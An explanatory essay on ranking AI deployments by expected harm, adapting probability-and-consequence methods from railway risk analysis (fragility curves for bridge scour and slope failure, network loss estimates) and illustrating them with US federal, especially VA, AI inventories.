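# Ranking AI deployments by expected harm, with methods from railway risk analysis

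## Probability, consequence and expected loss

Risk ranking is used to decide what to make safer first when there is too little money to make everything safer. Engineers who look after bridges, dams or power lines estimate how likely each one is to fail and the resulting loss in money, injuries or lives, then set priorities by the product of the two. Organisations that run many AI systems face a similar choice, because the systems differ greatly in the harm they could do and no safety team can test and watch all of them closely.

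US federal agencies have to list their uses of AI. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the total at 3,611 across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier. Agencies rated 445 of these "high-impact", which obliges them to test the system before deployment, assess its impact and monitor it for harm. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply. When the news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies about the deadline, some had met it, some had reclassified their uses, and a few appeared to have missed it. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, quotes Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, who said the department no longer had the resources to keep a person checking AI work. Rojas would let AI agents run alone only with minimal privileges and a good risk management framework.

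The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national hospital system, accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses. Its inventory has 367 entries. The trade outlet MeriTalk counts 138 in operation, 21 in pilot and 136 still in development or purchase; the VA has retired the other 72. The list includes a staff chatbot with more than 95,000 users, a tool that helps clinicians find veterans at high risk of overdose or suicide, and a device that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy. A yes-or-no label separates the 215 high-impact uses from the other 152 but doesn't show which of the 215 a reviewer should examine first.

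Agencies can also fail to apply the high-impact label to a tool that staff use for much the same work as a labelled one. The VA inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) compared two ways clinicians use AI to draft notes. The VA had rated Ambient AI Scribe, which turns appointment conversations into clinical notes, as high-impact. Staff were also entering clinical information into two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, to get similar notes. The VA had not rated those tools high-impact, and its leaders likened them to search engines, but 79 of the 135 prompts that staff had shared on an internal application were clinical. The VA's health leadership has since agreed to the inspector general's recommendation on evaluating the chat tools as high-impact.

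A ranking has to sort uses rather than products, because a wrong dose in a patient's record does the same damage whichever tool produced it. The unit is a *deployment*, which is one AI system in one use, with its users, permissions and safeguards. Using VA GPT to draft a discharge summary is one deployment, and using it to tidy a meeting agenda is another.

### The three questions

The word "risk" has given its own specialists trouble. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the Society for Risk Analysis once set up a committee to define it. The committee worked for four years, gave up, and suggested that each author explain what he meant. The definition that engineers still teach comes from the first issue of the society's own journal. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: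 what can go wrong, how likely that is, and how bad the consequences would be. One set of answers makes a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. In Kaplan's later example, one line of such a list is a fire or explosion with a probability of 0.01% and consequences of $100,000, two injuries, environmental problems and some embarrassment. The definition allows for several kinds of damage in one line because x can be a list of quantities as well as a single number.

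Kaplan and Garrick also separated risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, and risk includes the chance that it causes harm. The ocean is a hazard, but crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than on a large liner because the liner has more safeguards. The definition of an AI deployment should therefore include its safeguards, since the same language model poses a different risk when a pharmacist checks its output.

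Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 analysis of accidents at American nuclear plants, had complained that no list of scenarios is ever complete and that the missing ones were the ones to worry about. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete and added scenario N+1, which covers everything not listed elsewhere. Analysts then have to give that scenario a probability, starting from the evidence that nothing of the kind has happened yet. That is some evidence of a low probability for a type of plant with decades of operation, but very little for an AI deployment three months old, so scenario N+1 may deserve a larger share of the total for the deployment than an engineer would give it for a bridge.

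Kaplan and Garrick preferred to define risk as "probability *and* consequence" rather than the common "probability *times* consequence", because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. Instead of a single number, they drew a curve that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. One of their examples comes from a hearing on moving spent nuclear fuel by train. For a 1,000-mile shipment, the chance that an accident exposes at least one person to at least the smallest dose considered was about 12 in a million. The chance that at least 1,000 people receive a dose a million times larger was about 4 in a billion. Averaging these cases would lose most of the information needed at the hearing.

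Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, similarly calls the average insufficient for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to extreme losses. But risk curves can't always be ranked. If one deployment has the higher chance of small losses and another the higher chance of large ones, neither risk is simply bigger, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded that two risks may have no order until somebody reduces each to a number. Anyone with 215 systems and one budget needs an order. Expected loss is the usual way to get one, although it discards information contained in the curves.

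### Computing an expected loss

A *failure* is an event in which a deployment does not do what it must and may cause harm. The *consequence* is the size of the loss if the failure happens, and *exposure* is how often people use the system in a given period. *Expected loss* is the sum of probability times consequence over all possible failures. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, an open textbook page, measures expected loss in euros per year when engineers express the damage in money. When the losses are harms to people, *expected harm* is the better name.

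Suppose a hypothetical deployment drafts 200,000 clinical notes a year and can fail in two ways. Multiplying the probability of each type of failure per note by the exposure, 200,000 notes, gives the expected number of failures of that type per year.

| Failure | Probability per note | Failures per year | Consequence of each | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small error that a clinician spots and corrects | 1 in 50 | 4,000 | $5 | $20,000 |
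| Wrong dose that nobody spots and that injures a patient | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Both together | | 4,000.2 | | $220,000 |

Nearly all the failures are small errors, but they account for only about 9% of the expected loss. Halving the small errors would cut the error rate by about half and save $10,000 a year, while halving the dose errors would save $100,000 a year and barely change the error rate.

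The example also supports Kaplan and Garrick's warning. No actual year costs $220,000. If the dose errors occur independently, about 82 years in 100 pass without one and cost around $20,000, while most of the others bring one injury and cost just over $1 million. The average is a sound basis for comparing this deployment with 200 others over a long period, but a poor guide to how much money the hospital should keep in reserve or how the patient's family will see the injury.

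### Reliability and risk

The error rate in the example measures *reliability*, or how often something fails, while *risk*, in the sense of expected loss, concerns how much people lose. Everyday usage and some professional usage blur the two. Paté-Cornell notes, for example, that "risk" can mean only the probability that a system fails within a given time.

Eisenberg and Alderson (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems*, formally distinguish reliability analysis from risk analysis. Both can start from the same scenarios and probabilities. The reliability analyst sets a threshold, counts every scenario beyond it as a failure and adds up the probabilities of those scenarios, regardless of how far beyond the threshold each one lies. The risk analyst weights the size of each loss by its probability.

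Their example is a small power system with a 10% chance of a blackout that leaves 15 megawatt-hours of demand unserved, and a 1% chance of one that leaves 1,000 unserved. With the threshold at 10 megawatt-hours, both count as failures:

Probability of failure = 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11

Expected loss = (0.10 × 15) + (0.01 × 1,000) = 11.5 megawatt-hours

The large blackout contributes one eleventh of the first figure and 87% of the second. Because the weights differ so much, the two measures can rank the same two items in opposite orders, which is called a *rank reversal*.

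Grid planners use both figures, under the names loss-of-load probability and expected unserved energy. Reliability engineers usually work with measures such as mean time to failure and mean time to repair. These suit people who want to keep one kind of machine running, or who are comparing two versions of a product whose failure has similar consequences. Expected loss suits people who have to divide money among unlike things. Eisenberg and Alderson point out that a reliability analyst puts most effort into finding the conditions under which a system fails and the chance of reaching them, while a risk analyst has to measure the consequences of failure.

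On this division, accuracy figures for AI systems measure reliability. Oliverio (2026), in *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*, describes a VA tool that drafts answers on memoranda about veterans' exposure to toxic substances. The VA puts its accuracy at 98.12% and says it has helped with more than 181,000 forms. If the percentage applies to whole forms, about 3,400 forms contained a mistake. If a claims processor notices every mistake and spends two dollars' worth of time on each, the loss is $6,800. If one mistake in a hundred goes unnoticed and costs a veteran $20,000 in benefits, the loss is $680,000. Both sums are guesses, and both are compatible with the published accuracy.

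That tool at least has an error rate and a count of uses. VA OIG found no way to measure how widely staff used the general chat tools in clinical care, or to identify AI-written notes afterwards. The exposure and the probability of failure are therefore both unknown. The VA has since begun working with the Defense Health Agency to let staff report AI-related events through the existing patient safety system.

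### Why railways

Railway engineers have long had to set priorities under similar pressures. Britain's national network has about 30,000 bridges and tunnels, about 22,000 large culverts, and between 19,000 and 20,000 kilometres of cuttings, embankments and natural slopes, according to *Strategic Risk Chapters Chapter 6b* (2025) by the Office of Rail and Road, the country's rail safety regulator. Most of these assets date from before 1900, the construction details of some have been lost, and the regulator sees no quick and practicable way to bring them up to modern standards. Their owner, Network Rail, therefore has to choose which to work on first.

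Few of the assets fail in a given year, and the losses vary widely when they do. In 2020 a gable wall at Northwich station dropped 13 tons of material onto a platform and injured nobody. If the platform had been crowded, the collapse could have killed people, though the wall would have been equally likely to fail. In August that year a train near Carmont in Scotland hit material that heavy rain had washed out of a drain, and three people died. Precautions also cause losses, since restricting trains in bad weather causes delays across the network.

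The regulator's record includes a case in which risk fell but reliability did not improve. Several passenger trains derailed in the wet summer of 2012 after earthworks gave way. Because nobody could strengthen all the slopes quickly, the regulator required Network Rail to work out where a failure would do most damage and focus its bad-weather plans there. About as many earthworks failed afterwards as before, but there were far fewer derailments, with none between Network Rail's response and September 2016. Anyone tracking only reliability would have concluded that the money had achieved nothing. Derailments are rare, so luck may explain part of the drop, but the regulator credits better management of consequences, and the weather was getting worse over the same period.

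The Carmont derailment shows a limit to this success. The material came from a drain, not a failed slope, and the industry had long treated drains as "secondary" assets because their failure harms the railway only by causing something else to fail, such as a cutting. The regulator calls this a mistake that led to drains being comparatively neglected. A ranking is only as good as the analyst's tracing of such indirect consequences, and this will also be true for an AI deployment whose output feeds another system.

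Little published work applies these methods to AI, so the comparison has to rest largely on reasoning from one field to the other. The question is whether we can use probability weighted by consequence to rank AI deployments, and spending on making them safer, when the possible harms differ by orders of magnitude. The railway method comes first. It starts with the *fragility curve*, which gives the probability that an asset fails as a function of *load*, the measured severity of what it faces, such as the size of a flood. Engineers then attach losses to each failure, and ranking by expected loss can disagree with ranking by probability alone. The evidence on how often and how badly AI systems fail comes next, to establish whether anyone can supply the numbers the method needs and use them to choose among safety measures. The method is hardest to apply where an average hides what matters: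 very rare catastrophes, many systems failing together, and attackers who deliberately pick the weakest point. The practical alternative to an expected-loss ranking is the set of rules that lawmakers and AI companies already use to combine probability and severity.

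## Fragility curves and the chance of failure at a given load

In the clinical-notes example, each type of failure had a single probability per note. A railway bridge's probability of failure depends on the size of the flood, so engineers estimate it separately for each size and plot the results as a fragility curve. *Fragility Modeling of Power Grid Infrastructure for Addressing Climate Change Risks* (Karagiannakis, Panteli and Argyroudis, 2025) traces the method to studies of how nuclear power plants would withstand earthquakes. Engineers now draw such curves for bridges, slopes, pylons and chemical plants.

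Most of the curves have the same mathematical form, called lognormal:

F(y) = Φ(ln(y/θ)/β)

Here y is the load and F(y) is the probability that the asset fails at that load. θ is the median load, at which this probability is one half. Because ln is the natural logarithm, the expression in brackets is negative for loads below the median and positive for loads above it. The dispersion, β, controls how gradually the probability rises. If β is small, nearly all assets of the type fail at about the same load, and if it is large, some fail at low loads while others survive loads far above the median. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, Φ(−2) is about 0.02, Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. According to GEM's *Lognormal Fragility Functions*, a technical guide to earthquake modelling, this form of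 curve is the most widely used in that field.

Two fragility curves can cross. Suppose a hypothetical bridge A has a median load of 200 and a dispersion of 0.5, and a bridge B has a median of 400 and a dispersion of 1.5. At a load of 100, A has an 8% chance of failing and B an 18% chance. At a load of 400, A's chance is 92% and B's is 50%. An engineer who ranks the two by probability of failure must therefore specify a load or average over all the loads the bridges are likely to meet.

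Engineers also use *vulnerability curves*, which are easy to confuse with fragility curves. A vulnerability curve gives the expected amount of physical damage at each load, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete destruction), while a fragility curve gives only the probability of failure (Dutel, 2026, *Vulnerability Modeling for the Adaptation of Physical Systems to Climate Change Extremes*). In a gale, a pylon with a 20% chance of collapsing could have the same expected damage as one certain to lose a fifth of its structure, but the second may still hold up the power line. Where partial damage matters, engineers can draw several fragility curves for one asset, such as one each for minor, moderate, severe and complete damage.

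### Three ways to obtain a curve

Engineers can calculate a fragility curve from a physical model, fit it to records of past failures, or ask experts to estimate it. Karagiannakis and colleagues consider records the most realistic source, because they reflect everything that affected the real assets. However, there are few records, and most come from mild events. Physical models can cover loads and designs that nobody has observed, but their accuracy is limited by how well the modeller understands those loads and designs. Expert judgement can fill gaps in the data, but its biases are harder to control. Many analysts combine sources. *Formulating, Fitting and Fusing Fragility Functions (F5)* (Hariri Ardebili and Sattar, 2026), a technical note from the US standards institute NIST, describes ways to merge several curves into one.

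*Analysing the effect of rainfall on railway embankments using fragility curves* (Reale, Gavin and Martinovic, 2018) uses a physical model of the steep embankments that Irish railway builders made in the mid-1800s by tipping soil from horse-drawn carts. The soil in the model has a friction angle of 36 degrees, roughly the steepest slope it could hold on its own, but the embankments slope at 40, 45 or 50 degrees. They stand because of suction, in which water in the fine pores pulls the grains together. When it rains, a wet layer spreads down from the surface, losing suction and gaining weight. If the layer gets deep enough, it slides off.

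Reale and colleagues calculated how deep the wet layer would be after each hour of rain at 5 millimetres an hour. For each depth, they used the uncertainty about the soil's strength to work out the probability that the soil would be too weak to hold the layer. In the resulting curves, the load is the number of hours of rain, and steeper slopes withstand fewer hours. The curves also depend heavily on the soil's permeability (how easily water passes through it), which is notoriously hard to measure. Raising or lowering the permeability by 50% greatly changed how many hours of rain a failure required. Reale and colleagues had not yet checked the curves against real landslides.

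Simulation can also supply failure data missing from historical records. *Scour-Dependent Fragility of Railway Bridges* (2026) covers a three-span railway bridge in southwest China, with peak ground acceleration in an earthquake as the load. The researchers scaled each of 26 recorded earthquakes to twelve strengths, from 0.1 to 1.2 times the acceleration of gravity (g). They ran these on a computer model of the bridge with six depths of riverbed washed away from its foundations, for a total of 1,872 runs. For each strength and depth, they estimated the probability of failure as the share of the 26 runs in which a part of the bridge passed a damage threshold, then fitted a lognormal curve to those shares. For complete destruction of a pier on an intact riverbed, the fitted median was 1.29 g, which is stronger than any shaking they simulated, so the top of that curve is an extrapolation.

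*Risk from soil cutting failures*, by the British rail industry's safety body, RSSB, matches reported slope failures in soil cuttings to detailed rainfall data to estimate the probability that a cutting fails in an hour with a given amount of rain. An average cutting gets more than 10 millimetres of rain in three hours for about 35 hours a year, less than 0.4% of the time, but 18% of the failures happened in those hours. A failure was therefore about 55 times as likely in one of those hours as in any other hour. The failure rate rose gradually up to 45 millimetres in three hours and then much faster. Above 50 millimetres, it was more than 300 times the rate at 10 to 15 millimetres.

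Still, 82% of the failures came outside extreme rain, because a cutting spends nearly all its time in ordinary weather. To get an annual probability of failure, an engineer has to combine the fragility curve with the frequency of each load:

P = ∫ F(y) g(y) dy

Here g(y) is the probability density of the year's largest load. A steep curve adds little to the yearly chance of failure if the loads at its upper end almost never occur.

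### Fitting a curve to bridge failures

The most detailed British curve concerns *scour*, the washing away of the riverbed around a bridge's foundations. Lamb, Garside and colleagues (2019), in *A Probabilistic Model of the Economic Risk to Britain’s Railway Network*, built it from records of railway bridges that had failed in floods since 1846. They started from a catalogue of 138 failures. Removing bridges over estuaries, where scour may work differently, and one misclassified case left 100, in 54 floods. They counted a bridge as failed if it had wholly or partly collapsed and could no longer carry traffic.

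Lamb and colleagues measured load by the flood's *return period*, the average time between floods at least that large at the same place. The depth and speed of the water would have been more natural measures, but nobody recorded them at most of the bridges. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, whether on a Highland stream or on the Severn, so they could pool data from bridges over rivers of very different sizes.

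The bridges fall into three groups, and each group contributes a different term to the fit:

- For 51 failures, researchers had estimated the flood's return period from rainfall and river records, earlier studies and newspaper reports. Each of these contributes the probability density of failing at that load, f(y).
- For the other 49 failures, the load is unknown. Lamb and colleagues assumed it was no greater than y*, the largest flood they could estimate for the site from river gauges. Each contributes F(y*), the probability of failing at or below that load.
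- The 8,877 railway bridges that now cross rivers and floodplains are treated as survivors. Each has withstood its own largest estimated flood, so it contributes 1 − F(y*).

The gauge data cover 494 stations from 1960 to 2008. For each bridge, Lamb and colleagues averaged the return periods at the five nearest gauges, giving more weight to closer ones. The rail network averaged 22,291 kilometres between 1830 and 2003 but was 16,493 kilometres long in 2003, so they gave each surviving bridge a weight of 1.35, which makes the 8,877 bridges count as about 12,000.

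Multiplying all the terms gives the *likelihood*, which measures how well a given pair of θ and β accounts for the observations. Lamb and colleagues first calculated it for 250,000 pairs, then searched more finely around the best ones until they found the maximum. They did this three times, adding one group of bridges at a time.

| Data in the fit | Median load θ, in years | Dispersion as tabled | Chance of failure in a 100-year flood | Chance of failure in a 1,000-year flood |
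|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with known load | 145 | 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| All failures | 35 | 8.1 | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| All failures and survivors | 88,239 | 18.4 | 0.010 | 0.062 |

Lamb and colleagues report the two probabilities in the bottom row, with ranges of 0.002 to 0.02 for the 100-year flood and 0.02 to 0.1 for the 1,000-year flood. The other four follow from their parameters and the lognormal formula.

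Anyone who puts the tabled dispersion of 18.4 straight into the formula gets 0.36 and 0.40, nowhere near the reported results. The formula reproduces them only if β is the natural logarithm of the tabled figure, ln 18.4 = 2.91:

100-year flood: ln(100/88,239) = −6.78, then −6.78/2.91 = −2.33, and Φ(−2.33) = 0.010

1,000-year flood: ln(1,000/88,239) = −4.48, then −4.48/2.91 = −1.54, and Φ(−1.54) = 0.062

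The 18.4 in the table is therefore the factor by which one standard deviation of the curve multiplies or divides the return period. The four calculated probabilities in the table use the logarithms of 5.1 and 8.1 in the same way.

### The effect of leaving out survivors

Leaving out the bridges that survived raises the estimated chance of failure in a 100-year flood from 1% to 41% or 69%. The arithmetic is the same in each case, but a fit to failures alone describes how large the flood was when a bridge fell, not the chance that a bridge falls in a flood of that size. If 1,000 bridges meet a 100-year flood and ten collapse, accident reports record the ten collapses but not the 990 bridges that survived. A list of AI incidents has the same gap unless someone also counts the uses in which nothing went wrong.

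Such an error can distort a ranking. If an engineer fitted one curve to failed bridges only and another to all slopes, failed or not, the bridges would look about 40 times more fragile than they are in a 100-year flood, and money would go to them unnecessarily. The order of the bridges relative to each other might not change, since the error would exaggerate the fragility of all of them equally.

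The largest flood in the record has an estimated return period of 2,000 years, and at that load the fitted curve gives only about a 10% chance of failure. The data constrain the lower end of the curve, and the lognormal form determines the rest, so the median of 88,239 years isn't a prediction about a flood of that size. The two probabilities that Lamb and colleagues report lie within the range of floods in the record, though few bridges have experienced a 1,000-year flood.

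Lamb and colleagues tested the curve by combining it with a statistical model of floods across Britain. They simulated 1,000 sets of 54 floods. Among floods that brought down at least one bridge, the average was 1.97 bridge failures per flood, close to the historical average of 1.85 (100 failures in 54 floods). The test isn't independent, because the same 100 failures were used to build the curve.

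The comparison also leaves out how often such floods happen. Suppose each bridge's largest flood is drawn independently each year, so that a 100-year flood comes once a century on average. The integral of F(y)g(y) then gives about 0.0007 failures per bridge per year, or roughly six a year across 8,877 bridges. The record has 100 failures in 167 years, or 0.6 a year. Lost records may explain some of this tenfold gap, but the fit itself probably explains more. The fit counts each surviving bridge once, at its largest flood, although the bridge also survived every smaller one. It also compares failures since 1846 with floods since 1960, which understates what the older bridges have withstood. Lamb and colleagues acknowledge the second point but expect it to have little influence.

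It is therefore safer to read 0.010 as the share of bridges too weak for a 100-year flood than as a separate 1% chance of failure in each such flood. The difference matters when comparing these bridges with cuttings whose failure rate RSSB calculated hour by hour, or when adding up yearly losses from the curve.

### What experts estimated instead

*Vulnerability of bridges to scour* (Lamb, Aspinall and colleagues, 2017), published two years before the fitted curve and with the same lead author, reports estimates from a workshop of 19 experts in London. Twelve were from Britain and the rest from the United States, Canada and New Zealand. For each type of bridge and size of flood, every expert gave a central estimate of the probability of failure, and a low and a high value. The range was intended to leave a 5% chance that the true probability was below the low value and a 5% chance that it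 was above the high one.

The organisers first asked the experts control questions with known answers. They scored each expert on how often the true value fell within the expert's stated range and how narrow that range was. Experts who did well on both counts got more weight in the pooled result. When the group considered how large a flood should trigger an inspection, the median answer was a 26-year flood with equal weights but a 5.6-year flood with weights based on performance.

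For a 25-year flood, the experts put the chance of failure at around 1% or less, with a range from about 0.01% to a few per cent. For a 500-year flood, their central estimate was below 20% for a well-maintained bridge on good foundations in a stable channel, and nearer 50% for a poorly maintained bridge or one with weak foundations in an unstable channel. But they thought the true figure could be anywhere from below 1% to close to 95%. Weighting the experts by performance did little to narrow that range.

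The fitted curve gives about 0.25% for a 25-year flood and 4% for a 500-year flood. Both values lie within the experts' ranges, though the second is well below their central estimates. Lamb, Garside and colleagues say that using observed failures cut the uncertainty by up to a factor of ten, but part of the difference comes from what each study measured. The experts counted any damage that threatened safety or disrupted service and needed repair, whereas the later study counted only collapses. The experts also assessed particular types of bridge, while the curve describes an average over the whole network. The curve's range of 0.002 to 0.02 covers statistical error in θ and β, but not the chance that the model has the wrong form or that the surviving bridges have withstood more than the gauges show.

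### What the method assumes

A fragility curve needs a load that is measurable and closely connected with failure. Return period meets the first requirement better than the second. In November 2009 a railway bridge at Feltham in west London failed in a flood to which Lamb, Garside and colleagues assign a return period of one year, a very low load on their scale. Debris had blocked the bridge's arch, and the water undermined an abutment. The experts in 2017 had ranked the frequency and amount of debris slightly above peak flow as a measure of load, but there is no national record of debris from which to fit a curve. For an AI deployment the load might be the difficulty of a task, which is harder to measure than the flow of a river.

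The asset also has to stay much the same while the data accumulate, which railway slopes don't. *Bayesian Emulation of Geotechnical Deterioration Curves Using Quadratic and B-Spline Hierarchical Models* (2024) describes how weather, the seasons and traffic gradually weaken British earthworks, many of them over 150 years old and built too steep. For the simulated bridge in China, an earthquake of 0.9 g had a 69% chance of severely damaging a pier with the riverbed intact, and an 88% chance with 6.8 metres of riverbed washed away. Floods can also weaken a bridge. The 2017 experts gave a bridge more than a 50% chance of failing in a 1,000-year flood if a 100-year flood had already struck and nobody had done any maintenance since. Engineers can allow for such changes by drawing a separate curve for each condition of the asset, provided they know which condition it is in. An AI supplier can change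 the model behind a deployment overnight, after which the old failure records may describe a system that no longer exists.

The integral for P treats the load as independent of the asset's weakness. This usually seems safe for rain, which falls on strong and weak slopes alike, but Network Rail's *Shap Cutting derailment*, a safety bulletin on a landslip in northern England, describes an exception. An inspection on 24 September 2025 had found that parts of a drain halfway up the slope were performing very poorly. Investigators believe that in the heavy rain before the derailment, a blockage made the drain discharge water onto the slope below, increasing the load where the slope was failing. A nearby rain gauge would not have recorded this extra water. Engineers can correct for this dependence by treating the drain and the slope as one asset. The correction is harder when attackers study an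 AI system and aim at its weak points, because strengthening one point changes where they attack next.

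## Putting a loss on each failure

A yearly probability of failure treats a bridge on a quiet branch line and one on a main line into London as equals. To compare them by expected loss, an engineer multiplies the probability of failure at each load by the loss that would follow, then adds up the results over all the loads the bridge could meet. For one bridge, Lamb and colleagues use a formula that comes to this:

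μ = ∫ z(y) F(y) g(y) dy

Here μ is the expected loss and z(y) is the loss if the bridge fails in a flood of size y. The fragility curve F(y) and the flood density g(y) are the same as before.

If the loss is the same in every flood, μ is the yearly probability of failure times that loss. The loss often varies, because a very large flood may also close the line that trains would have used as a detour. The table gives a rough calculation for a hypothetical bridge, with three bands of flood in place of the integral. The chances of failure come from the fitted British curve, read at a 25-year, a 300-year and a 2,000-year flood.

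| Return period of the year's largest flood | Chance per year | Chance of failure | Journeys lost if the bridge fails | Expected journeys lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 years | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 200,000 | 45 |
| 100 to 1,000 years | 0.009 | 0.025 | 200,000 | 45 |
| Over 1,000 years | 0.001 | 0.10 | 1,000,000 | 100 |

The largest floods cause 18% of the failures but 53% of the loss. Multiplying the yearly probability of failure by the usual loss of 200,000 journeys would give an expected loss of 110 journeys a year instead of 190.

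### From one bridge to the network

The loss from one bridge failing depends on which others are still standing, so the analyst has to assign a loss to each combination of failures in the network. For a given flood, the analyst multiplies the loss from each possible combination by its probability in that flood and adds up the results. Averaging these totals over all floods gives the expected loss for the network.

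Lamb and colleagues made this manageable by working with stretches of line. They mapped the 8,877 bridges onto 2,047 stretches, a little over four bridges to each, and assumed that a stretch closes if any bridge on it fails. The probability of closure is one minus the probability that every bridge survives:

P(closure) = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ)

Four bridges that each have a 1% chance of failing in a flood give the stretch a 3.9% chance of closing.

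They then estimated how many journeys would be lost in each closure. Timetables gave the number of trains on each route, and the regulator's station counts gave the number of passengers entering, leaving and changing trains. From these they worked out the daily journeys between stations, assigning more of them to busier destinations. For each closure, a program searched for the shortest alternative route. If there was none, they counted all the journeys through the closed stretch as lost. Otherwise, they assumed some passengers would still give up because of the longer trip, and took the rate at which demand falls with distance from an industry forecasting handbook. Only 19 of the 2,047 stretches would lose more than 50,000 journeys a day if closed.

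The number of possible combinations of closed stretches has more than 600 digits. Lamb and colleagues therefore calculated the loss for each closure on its own and for 34,370 combinations of up to six closures among those 19 stretches. They applied the results to 43,000 simulated floods, which represent 10,000 years at 4.3 floods a year. The simulation reproduces the tendency of rivers to run high at the same time, but once the flood at each bridge is known, each bridge fails or survives independently of the others.

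Most of the simulated floods would cause little disruption, and a few would cause a great deal. The average is 10,954 disrupted journeys per flood for each day of disruption, about three-quarters of it from several stretches closing at once. This average already allows for the chance that nothing fails. Two multiplications turn it into an annual loss:

10,954 journeys a day × 174 days = 1,905,996 journeys per flood

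1,905,996 journeys × 4.3 floods a year = about 8.2 million journeys a year

That is about 0.5% of the 1.7 billion journeys on the network each year. Lamb and colleagues valued the lost journeys as a share of the network's total benefit to passengers, which the consultancy Oxera estimated in 2014 at between £1.2 billion and £12 billion a year. Half a per cent of that is between £6 million and £60 million, or about 70p to £7 per journey. The tenfold range comes entirely from Oxera's estimate and doesn't include uncertainty about bridges, floods or repairs.

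### How reliable the annual figure is

The 174 days is the average closure after four scour failures: 54 days at Lamington in Scotland, 87 at Malahide in Ireland, about 180 at Feltham and 377 at Glanrhyd in Wales. Without Glanrhyd, the average would be 107 days and the annual loss about 5 million journeys. Busy lines also probably reopen sooner. Lamington is on the main line between London and Glasgow, while Glanrhyd is on a rural line through central Wales. If this pattern holds generally, multiplying the average closure by the average daily loss overstates the total.

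The historical record gives a stronger reason for doubt. The fitted curve seems to imply a tenfold excess of failures, which carries over into the annual loss. The record contains 54 floods, about one every three years. At that rate, an average loss of 8.2 million journeys a year means about 25 million lost per flood, or 146,000 a day for 174 days. Yet the floods brought down fewer than two bridges each on average, and few stretches carry enough traffic to lose even a third of that many journeys a day.

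The record may understate the true average, since it is short and the simulation includes floods worse than any recorded. *Infrastructure network risk analysis*, a summary from JBA Trust, the research charity where two of the authors work, describes these floods as very extreme but statistically plausible. Even so, the true loss to passengers may well be below £6 million a year.

Other simplifications make the figure too high or too low. Passengers who switch to a bus or car count as lost journeys, which overstates the loss. The calculation also understates the loss by leaving out freight, repairs, delays from speed restrictions, and losses to businesses that depend on the line. Those losses can be large. Lamb and colleagues cite an estimate of more than £1 billion for the collapse of the coastal line at Dawlish in south-west England.

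The model's main limitation for setting priorities is that it uses one fragility curve for all the bridges. Bridges with deep and shallow foundations get the same probability of failure in the same flood, so the model can't rank individual bridges by fragility. It can still separate stretches of line by the floods they face, the number of bridges on them and the journeys at stake. Lamb and colleagues suggest using it as a first screening to decide where engineers should investigate in detail. Two stretches with the same traffic, floods and number of bridges would tie, even if one of them included a much weaker bridge.

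### Lost journeys and lost lives

Scour can also kill people. Lamb and colleagues took the expected harm from the 2018 version of the Safety Risk Model, which RSSB maintains for the whole British network. It puts derailments of passenger trains from scour and similar water damage at 0.00362 a year, or one in about 276 years. The expected harm is 0.00943 *fatalities and weighted injuries* (FWI) a year, a unit in which each injury counts as a fraction of a death. At the £1.9 million that the industry then assigned to preventing one fatality, the safety loss is:

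0.00943 × £1,900,000 = about £18,000 a year

The lowest estimate of the passengers' loss, £6 million, is more than 300 times as large. Dividing it by ten, to match the historical rate of bridge failures, would still leave it more than 30 times as large.

One reason for the gap is that a collapse endangers only the people on trains that reach the bridge before somebody stops the traffic, while the closure affects all the line's users for months. The other is that in extreme floods staff already watch bridges more closely, slow the trains and sometimes close the line, so a bridge is less likely to fall under a train. The £18,000 is the loss that remains with these precautions in place, and it doesn't measure how many people would die without them. To value a precaution, an analyst would have to estimate the loss with and without it. The remaining risk may have fallen further since 2018. According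 to RSSB's *Asset integrity*, the modelled risk of train accidents from failing structures is at its lowest for more than five years, mainly because the risk from bridge failures has fallen.

The precautions also disrupt journeys, and neither the £18,000 nor the £6 million includes the cost of that disruption. They can cause injuries too. RSSB explains that slowing trains in bad weather causes delays, which lead to crowded stations, frustrated passengers and more assaults on staff. In some conditions this added harm can exceed the reduction in derailment risk. Better information makes this trade-off less severe. Between Preston and Gretna in north-west England, Network Rail replaced blanket speed restrictions with limits based on a model of the risk from rain. RSSB credits the change with reducing disruption during extreme rainfall.

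Railways still put safety first, partly because the law treats harm to people differently from lost journeys. A British railway company must reduce risks to people "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. Passengers' lost journeys are a matter for ordinary business planning.

No court has defined exactly what "grossly" means. *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), a review by the engineering consultancy Arup for the rail regulator and Network Rail, cites rules of thumb from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. These allow spending of up to twice the benefit for low risks to the public and up to ten times the benefit for high ones. Even at ten times, removing all the remaining risk of these derailments would justify spending only about £180,000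 a year. Most of the economic case for strengthening bridges further therefore rests on preventing disruption to journeys, although stronger bridges would also protect lives.

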